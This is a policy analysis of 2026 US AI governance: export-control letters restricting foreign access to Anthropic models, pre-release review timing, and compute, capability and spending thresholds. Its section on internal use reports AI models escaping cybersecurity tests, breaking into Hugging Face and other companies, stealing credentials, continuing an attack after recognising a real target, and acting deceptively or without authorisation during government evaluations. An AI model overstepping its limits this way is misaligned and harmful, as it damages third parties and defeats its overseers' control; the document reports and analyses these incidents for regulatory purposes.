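The table applies the usual reading of the rules and the June letter to a few cases. It shows only whether an export has taken place. An export needs a licence only if some provision requires one.

| What happens | Usual reading | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Canada | Export | Export |
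| A French engineer without permanent residence works directly with the weights in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export | Deemed export |
| A French student in Ohio asks Fable a question | No export | Deemed export |
| A Canadian employee of an American company asks Fable a question from Toronto | No export | Export |
| An American on holiday in Paris asks Fable a question | No export | Probably an export, since Paris is a foreign destination |
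| A French citizen with permanent residence asks Fable a question from Ohio | No export | No export |

The two readings give the same result whenever someone abroad or a foreign person obtains the weights. A letter that controlled only the weights would therefore have had a much firmer legal basis. Fable's customers would hardly have noticed it, but it would still have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

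### Two arguments for treating access as an export

The government could reply that a user can obtain much of a model's value without access to its weights by distilling it, which means training another model on many of its answers. If the copy has the original's hacking skill, keeping the original's weights in the United States may do little for national security. Anthropic is poorly placed to dismiss this argument, because it has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

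Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer then runs a version called object code, which people can barely read. With much work, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. Yet section 734.13(a)(2) excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If handing over object code isn't a release even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it, it is hard to see why answering a question should be a release just because someone could distill the model.

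This is a good answer for foreign users inside the United States, but the object-code exclusion is part of the deemed-export rule and has little bearing on users abroad. The distillation argument has a more basic weakness because it depends on volume. A user cannot copy Fable just by asking for help with a spreadsheet. The argument might support a limit on foreign customers who send millions of suspicious requests, and a provider could detect some of those, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for even a single question.

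Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology. If a model explains to a user abroad how to develop a product that export law restricts, such as certain software for cyberattacks, the answer could count as information necessary for developing that product. The provider has plainly sent the answer to the user, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the user has received the model. A separate Just Security article on model outputs gives the example of someone in a restricted country using an American model to write code for missile guidance, which keeping the weights secure would not prevent.

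This is probably the government's strongest argument, but it supports a different order from the one Lutnick sent. The letter named two models and did not mention particular answers or the restricted products they might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model hasn't yet written are at most potential access to technology, which is not a release under the 2016 rule. Most of Fable's answers would have had nothing to do with restricted products. An order based on Rozenshtein's theory would more naturally specify which kinds of answer to keep from foreign users and leave the provider to build the filters.

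To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein identifies this as the factual point on which the sides disagreed. If Anthropic was right that several other models could find the same flaws, the government would also have to explain why the ban did not cover them.

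The government might also point out that the Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. Those sanctions rest on another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers many kinds of transaction besides exports. The Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can use the Treasury's broader concept in its own regulations. The sanctions statute also protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

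Andrew Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that "what crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology". An attacker who can use a hosted model to break into a power company doesn't need a copy of the weights. This risk is a good reason to want a law about access, but it doesn't show that the present regulations already cover access. The Remote Access Security Act would be a step towards such a law.

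### Could the licence rule reach every foreigner?

Even if using Fable were an export, the government would still need a provision requiring a licence. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence services in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick relied on it to restrict users in other countries too, such as Canadian lawyers and British hospitals, without saying which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual support to fears that they could be diverted, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this basis unprecedented.

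The best defence of the letter's breadth is that a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade if Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were. A Chinese intelligence officer would not open an account under their own name, and could use a front company in a friendly country. Officials were already worried about Mythos partners with links to China, including, reportedly, a South Korean telecommunications company. But the same reasoning would justify requiring a worldwide licence for almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful, which would make the section's list of countries rather pointless. An agent could also use a front company in the United States, and the letter left American companies free to use both models.

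The other provision, section 4817, doesn't have that list of countries, but it raises a question of procedure. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they believe section 4817 requires before officials can identify a model as an emerging technology, and if not, what entitled it to skip those steps.

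Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, answered part of this in July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. That fairly describes how the bureau uses such letters under its ordinary regulations. But his answer, as reported, doesn't address the members' point that section 4817 has its own procedure. If they read the statute correctly, the department can't avoid that procedure by acting through a letter.

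A representative also asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination, not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done the analysis itself, Kessler said that was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI, the government's testing centre. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since officials might consider even very strong safeguards too weak for a model like this, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

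### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

A lawsuit by one of Anthropic's customers challenged the idea that access through the cloud releases a model. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that builds litigation software, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company also claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allowed. It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid the government to enforce it.

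The court never decided these questions. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case once Anthropic had restored access. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, reports the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Under the current rules, Legion probably had the better argument about access, but it has no judgment that another company could cite. Commerce still claims the power. It could clarify the legal basis for that claim by publishing a rule that names the abilities it is worried about, and the temporary control-list category that Mayer Brown suggests would serve this purpose. Until Commerce does so, or Congress passes a law on remote access, a developer that receives a similar letter will have to decide within hours whether to cut off its customers or risk criminal penalties on an untested point of law.

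## Internal use and changes after release

Timing a review to a model's release makes sense if the model can do little harm before outsiders get it and changes little afterwards. But in 2026, models that their developers never meant to release broke into other organisations' computers. Developers also keep changing models already on sale, sometimes without changing the name.

### Harm before release

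Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work before or without giving it to outsiders. Engineers have the model write code, and researchers use it to run experiments, including some that help build its successor. None of this counts as deployment under the California and New York laws, because their definitions of deployment require a third party. But California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

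Developers also test their models' hacking skills internally. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke in to get the answers to the test, which they took from Hugging Face's database. They also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure the most they could do.

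Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's models, which had broken out of a closed environment, Anthropic's had an open path to the internet. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the test machines were online while the model's instructions described them as offline.

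| Model | Released when the test ran? | Reported harm | Could a review before release have come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently | Break-in at Hugging Face; access to accounts on four other services | Yes, if Sol was already on sale |
| OpenAI's research prototype | No, and OpenAI never meant to release it | The same incident | No, because it had no release date |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Unclear | Theft of login details and access to several hundred rows of one company's data | Only if the launch came before the test |
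| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Unclear; a few partners had it from 9 June | Malicious code ran on 15 real systems, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure | Only if the test came after the federal red-teaming |
| Anthropic's internal research model | No, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported no plan for general release | Break-in at one company, which the model ended when it concluded that the target was real | No, because it had no release date |

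In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) described the federal tests as a way to gauge models' abilities "before they reach the wider world". Two of these five models were never going on sale, so a review tied to release would never have begun for them.

The Mythos 5 case is harder to judge because federal officials had red-teamed Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, before the June launch. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April but doesn't date each run. It identified all three only on 24 July, so it could not have told those officials about the Mythos incident even if it happened before their review.

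A timely review might not have helped much either. Officials would have learned that Sol was good at hacking, which OpenAI already suspected and was trying to measure. The failure was in the test's containment. A reviewer deciding whether partners should get a model has no particular reason to inspect the developer's test network, and nothing in the June order's 30-day review is aimed at that.

The known harm is modest, and Anthropic reports no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. But there are probably other cases that are not yet known. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, whereas neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 5 August OpenAI disclosed that two more models had escaped tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported escapes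 of its own the same day. By 10 September Anthropic had revealed a fourth incident, CBS News reported.

The British case matters for the design of a review because it shows that officials who test a powerful model can cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online while the institute, a government body, was evaluating them.

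### Does European law cover testing?

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. The Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

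Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays an opposing view from the same Euronews report, in which an unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

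Scannell's reading is the more natural one for a prototype that was never for sale. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and both companies believed their tests were sealed off. The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it covers work done before a model goes on the market and Sol may already have been on sale in Europe. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but OpenAI called only the prototype "pre-release". If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the Act could treat two models in the same break-in differently.

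The Commission may soon argue this point in formal proceedings. These could open in December or slip to January, Bloomberg's sources said, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, for which the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

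Even if the Commission's reading of the Act prevails, it gives officials no right to examine a test before it is run. According to the official, the Act applies only once an escaped model has affected someone in Europe. The threat of a fine may still persuade developers to contain their models more securely.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. It would also require them to report certain serious events, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but the reporting duty would apparently not cover it because it began in a structured test.

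### Changes after release

A developer can replace the weights behind an API overnight, so that customers sending the same requests to the same address get answers from a different model. If the new model is much more capable, the change is a new release for the purposes of safety review, even if the product's name stays the same. California's phrase "substantially modified version" seems broad enough to cover it.

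Further training is harder to classify because its effects don't depend on how much is done. A short training run might teach a model a company's writing style, or it might remove the model's refusals. Both changes would fall below the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models, but only the removal of refusals would concern a reviewer.

Providers can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider decides how much computing they may use for it. With more computing, the same model can try more approaches and check more of its work. OpenAI reported that its models used "a substantial amount of inference compute", meaning computing used to run a model, to find a way onto the internet. A reviewer who had tested them with little computing might have concluded that they couldn't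 do it. New tools, such as the ability to run programs, can have a similar effect. It would be odd to call every increase in computing or added tool a release, but a big enough change makes the earlier test results out of date.

Weakening a model's safeguards changes what users can get from it without changing what it can do. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. If a provider removes those safeguards for a customer, that customer therefore gets something quite different from the public product. A model's name may stay the same when its safeguards change, as Fable 5's did when it came back with a stricter filter.

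A rule could define a new release by a new version number, a measured gain in ability or a change in who has access. The table shows which changes would count as a new release under each definition.

| Change | New version number | Measured gain in ability | Change in access |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable weights under the old name | No | Yes, if the gain is large enough | No |
| Larger reasoning budget | No | Only if testers use the larger budget | No |
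| New tool | No | Only if testers include the tool | No |
| Looser filter for some customers | No | Only if testers leave the filter on | Only if the rule counts safeguards as part of access |
| Minor fixes under a new number | Yes | No | No |
| Partners' model opened to the public | No | No | Yes |
| Weights published for a model already on an API | No | No | Yes |

A version number is easy to check, but the developer chooses it. A company that wanted to avoid review could keep the old number for years, and one that wanted publicity could issue a new number for trivial changes.

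Measuring ability comes closest to the purpose of a review, but someone has to run the tests after every significant update. The baseline also matters. Suppose a rule requires a new review when a model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points, and a developer issues three updates that each add four. If officials compare each update with the one before, they review none of them, although the model has gained twelve points. Comparing each update with the last version they reviewed would trigger a review at the third.

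Changes in access are easy to observe, and a rule based on them would cover the publication of weights, which can happen long after the legal release date. But it would not cover a much stronger model offered to the same customers under the old name.

Anthropic has proposed a rule that would require developers to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they deploy a new model or add a "substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The rule would cover many new tools, but it might not cover loosening a filter, which adds no capability to the model, or publishing the model's weights.

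The best simple option is probably to require review after a large measured gain in capability or a significant widening of access, and to count weaker safeguards as wider access. The rule would need an exception for changes that only strengthen safeguards. Otherwise a developer that found a flaw in its filter would have to leave it unfixed while officials reviewed the repair.

A developer that updated its model every month and gave officials 30 days to examine each update would always be under review. Officials could instead repeat a short set of tests on each update and save the full review for large gains in capability.

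### Starting review earlier

One way to deal with harm that occurs before release is to start the review when training begins or when staff first use the model. The 2026 incidents are the most direct argument for this. Another is that, if AI does much of the work of building new models, a developer could use one unreleased model to make a much stronger one before officials had seen either. Researchers call a repeated cycle of this recursive self-improvement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that a stronger CAISI should measure it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

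At the start of training there is no finished model to test, so officials can only receive notice of the developer's plans. Biden's 2023 order required this kind of notice, and the EU's two-week notice can also come due during training. Such a notice is a small burden and helps officials decide which projects to examine.

First internal use is a better time for testing, but it is hard to define. A researcher may try an unfinished model for five minutes, and a company may then give it to thousands of employees over several weeks. It would be safer to start the review before a developer first runs a model as an agent in a serious hacking test, whatever the developer believes about the network. A rule could instead start the review when a developer first connects a model to the internet, since it can then reach other people's systems. That rule would have failed in all the July disclosures,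 because both companies thought their test environments prevented open internet access.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to supervise developers continuously instead of choosing a single moment for review. In May, its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that officials should decide which developers to review, not which models, because today's systems get their abilities from models, scaffolds and computing power together. The group's later blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, counts internal use as deployment, so safety standards and government examinations would apply even to a model that only employees can use.

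The blueprint's most unusual part concerns AI's role in building new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described it on 26 October. Large developers would file a confidential report with the government every quarter, much as listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would state how much of its computing went to research tasks that AI carried out autonomously, and what share of the results a person had checked. It would also state whether supervisors still had the time and information to judge the work and could step in before the company used it. If the degree of automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change.

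Auditors could check the computing figures against the developer's records. Estimates of how many researchers' work the AI had done are easier to inflate or understate, so the group would use them only as a supplement. The public would get summaries of the safety and oversight information and an annual government report covering all the developers together.

These reports would show whether research was speeding up but would not have prevented the break-ins. A developer can report accurately that AI does 60% of its experiments and still have a security flaw in its test network. The blueprint's examinations are more relevant to that problem, because a standing team of officials would inspect each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development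 or internal use. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Developers can object that early review would slow research. A company trains many experimental models that it soon discards, and a 30-day wait for each would be very expensive. This is a strong objection to requiring permission for every experiment, but a much weaker one to requiring notices and quarterly reports. Lax controls can also slow research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also reports a temporary halt in training.

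Tests of unfinished models can mislead in both directions. Officials may relax after seeing a weak early version that later training will make much more capable. They may also see a version without its final safety training and raise an alarm about behaviour that customers will never see. Anthropic's incidents show how much models from one company can differ. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was not, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. Early tests are therefore more useful for deciding how tightly to contain a model than for deciding whether to release it to the public.

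Early review could also expose secrets. An unreleased prototype can reveal what a company will sell next year and which training methods work, and a government office that held such information about every leading developer would attract spies. The blueprint would require security suited to the sensitivity of the filings and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, which competitors could otherwise use to obtain them. The exemption would not protect the files from hackers. Officials could reduce the risk by collecting figures on computing and human oversight while leaving the model weights on the developer's machines, and by inspecting test networks on site.

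## Which models and developers a rule would cover

Nobody could review every AI model before release. Companies, universities and hobbyists publish new ones every day, and most are harmless. A rule therefore has to specify which models or developers it covers. There are four main ways to do that:

- By training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. This measures the resources behind the model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.
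- By tested ability, such as a score on a hacking test. This measures what a model can do, or at least what the testers could get it to do.
- By the developer's size, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. This measures the company, whatever models it happens to be making.
- By position relative to the best current models, such as being less than six months behind them. This measures how advanced a model is, which is not quite the same as how dangerous it is.

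### Thresholds in the EU and three states

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk rules) | Above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption | Any provider of such a model |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Above 10^26 FLOP | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Above 10^26 FLOP | The same |

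The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, which is also less rigid. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules are for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Act uses compute as a proxy for this. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model below it.

Illinois counts the operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The firm calls the definitions in all three states "materially identical". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), however, says New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. Skadden may be describing the New York law as it stood before the March amendments.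 The difference would matter only for a model that passed 10^26 operations with computing costs of $100 million or less.

The states combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Their laws apply only to developers that train a model above the compute threshold. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

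A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because computing gets cheaper. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. By then, many models above the threshold may be well behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warned in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this could draw regulators' limited attention away from the most worrying systems. Legislators can raise the threshold or add a minimum cost, as California's did when they amended SB 1047, but they have to keep updating the rule as computing gets cheaper.

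### Working out the compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers: how many weights the model has, which engineers call its parameters, and how many tokens of text it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. This gives a common rule of thumb:

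training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

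Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only the weights in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would take 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is below both thresholds, even though the model is two and a half times as large as the first.

The main advantage of this method is that a company can do the calculation before it buys any computing time, and nobody has to test anything or agree on what counts as dangerous. But the formula covers only the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and developers now have several other ways to make a model more capable.

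One form of training after the first stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI used it to train o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers estimated that all training after the first stage used 10 to 20% of total training compute, and expected the share to grow. If later training made up 20% of the total for the 400-billion-parameter model, that total would rise from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

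A law can deal with that by counting the extra operations, as Illinois does. The harder problem is that an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one spent on training on text. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later. They think its training is unlikely to have reached 10^26 operations.

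Distillation can put a capable model even further below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/550 of the threshold. Generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10^23, since each token requires two operations per parameter and no backward step. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the second figure towards the new model's total, although in this example even the sum is only about a hundredth of the threshold.

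The formula also leaves out the computing used to run a model, since letting a model reason for longer adds nothing to its training total. A developer can also run hundreds of copies of a small model in parallel, each working on part of a larger task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a group is safer than one big model just because the small model took less computing to train.

Thresholds based on the amount of training raise questions about what to count. Developers often restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and it isn't obvious whether they should count the lost work. If a model goes on learning after its launch, every use might count as training. These questions have reasonable answers, but three state regulators could choose different ones, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to pick the most favourable one.

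Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, but officials can still use it as a simple first filter to decide which companies to ask for more information. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that no one has found a better technical proxy for dangerous capabilities.

### The classified hacking threshold

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on ability instead of compute. The Federal Register text does not define the "advanced cyber capabilities" that the classified test is meant to assess, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from the classified process. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order also does not set out any way to appeal.

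The framework that officials wrote to carry out the order is also secret. In October, the White House refused to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, 30 records that included the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). That month, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers.

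There are good reasons to keep parts of the test secret. A realistic hacking test might use software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing them would help attackers. Developers could train a model on published tasks, perhaps by accident, and its score would then be a poor measure of its ability on new ones. A developer that wanted to escape review could train its model to fail the published tasks. Foreign intelligence services could learn from a detailed public threshold which attacks the NSA finds hardest to defend against.

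Developers need to plan ahead, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. Suppose a company intends to give its partners a model on 1 March. For a full 30-day review, officials need access by 30 January. If the company learns only on 20 February that the order covers its model, it must either delay its partners' access or give officials only nine days to review the model.

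Secrecy might also prevent the researchers training a model from learning whether it was subject to review, even if a few colleagues with security clearances knew. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic pointed out that most employees of AI labs have no clearance.

The order partly addresses this problem by letting developers ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. That helps a large company that already suspects the answer more than one that has no reason to ask because it doesn't know its coding model has become good at hacking. An early answer may also be out of date by the time training ends.

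The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test tasks than for the threshold. The NSA could announce that the order covers any model able to break into a fully updated, widely used operating system without human help, but not disclose which systems it uses in the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly suggests that officials keep classified tests but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers can tell whether they are under review.

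Another concern is that nobody outside the government can check the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their staff already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. Independent assessment would help catch mistakes, though a developer would still have to wait for an answer.

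The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not count as a covered frontier model. Biden's 2023 order had a broader definition, which was public. That definition, quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, included models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

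The gap may be small for general-purpose models, which often improve in biology and programming together. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers under its separate agreements with developers. The gap is larger for specialised models that biologists train on genetic data, since these might never learn to program. The hacking test also doesn't directly measure whether a model deceives its developer or can speed up work on its successors.

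### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies. They wrote their proposal before Ball joined the White House's science office. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and note that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

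They argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. The next technical advance can make a threshold based on training methods obsolete, and they think o1 showed this. The list of companies spending billions on AI changes less often, and legislators without technical training can follow it. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a small government office concentrate on a few companies.

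One argument for supervising AI developers as whole institutions is based on a comparison with banking. The American government approves medicines one product at a time, which suits an industry where development is slow and a pill doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly managed, so regulators supervise the whole institution. AI developers resemble banks because they keep changing their models and safeguards after launch.

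Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire an employee who sabotages its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a very capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weak model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the agent could do harm by using the weak model's information.

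Under this approach, a legislature would not have to define a new model. A covered company would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report any decision likely to increase abilities substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new tool. This would address the problem of developers keeping an old version number to avoid review.

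They also object that using dangerous abilities as the trigger gives developers a reason not to look for them. The June order reduces this problem by having the government run the tests, but developers still decide whether to submit a model.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. This seems right for a well-known American developer, but less convincing for a foreign company whose accounts American officials can't inspect.

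A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small companies. The authors accept that regulating large developers would then not be enough, and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They expect the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, and recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. But events have moved quickly since they wrote in July 2025. Hacking ability that alarmed the government in April 2026 was available in a downloadable model by September.

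A size rule identifies the companies that officials should watch, but officials also need a way to choose which models to test before release, because a large developer may train hundreds in a year. The reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could guide that choice. Developers would have to report if they met the size rule, and officials would then use the models' measured abilities to decide which ones to examine.

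### Four hard cases

The table shows how each kind of rule would apply to the same four cases. The rules use the American compute threshold, a hacking test like the NSA's, the $1 billion spending figure and, for relative position, a lag of less than six months.

| Case | Training compute | Hacking test | Developer's spending | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialised hacking model | Not covered | Covered, if someone tests it | Not covered | Covered only if the comparison is of hacking skill |
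| Distilled copy of a leading model | Not covered | Covered, if enough skill carries over | Depends on who made it | Covered, if the copy is close enough |
| Firm that only builds on another company's API | Not covered | The provider's model may be covered | Not covered | The provider's model may be covered |
| Foreign open-weight model | Depends on its training | Covered, if it is good enough | Depends on the company | Covered, if it is close enough |

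Suppose a start-up trains the hacking model, with 8 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of computer code and reports of past attacks. Training takes about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, and might cost far less than $1 billion. Only a rule based on a test of hacking ability would reliably cover it, and even then the start-up would have to report the model or the government would have to learn of it some other way.

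A spending rule treats equally capable distilled copies of a model differently depending on who makes them. If a leading developer distills its own model, for example to sell a cheaper version, the rule covers the copy because it covers everything the company does. It does not cover a copy that a small company makes by collecting answers through the API, even though the small company probably has weaker security and less experience of testing.

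A firm that builds on an API trains nothing, so it has no training compute to count. Its payments to the provider also wouldn't count as research spending under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, which covers only work to develop or train models. Leaving such firms out is usually sensible, because the provider can be held responsible for the model. But the rules would not cover a firm whose tools made an ordinary model much better at hacking.

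This changes if the firm adapts the model. Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that small companies working from large models, including open-source ones, would "typically fall into that definition" of a frontier model, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. They have a point, because the law adds the operations used in later fine-tuning to those used in the original training run. A start-up that slightly modified a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have a model above the threshold. Whether the start-up "trained" that model is debatable, but with revenue below $500 million it would avoid the heaviest duties either way.

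A foreign open-weight model can meet any of the four tests, depending on how the developer made it and how good it is. But American officials often can't examine such a model before its developer publishes it.

### Chinese models and the limit of federal reach

The June order relies on developers volunteering, which Chinese companies have little reason to do. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the discussions, who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and added, "China doesn't care about that." A Chinese developer can put its weights online without the US government's permission.

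According to Axios, the framework also explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after developers release them. A person Axios quoted described limits on using Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

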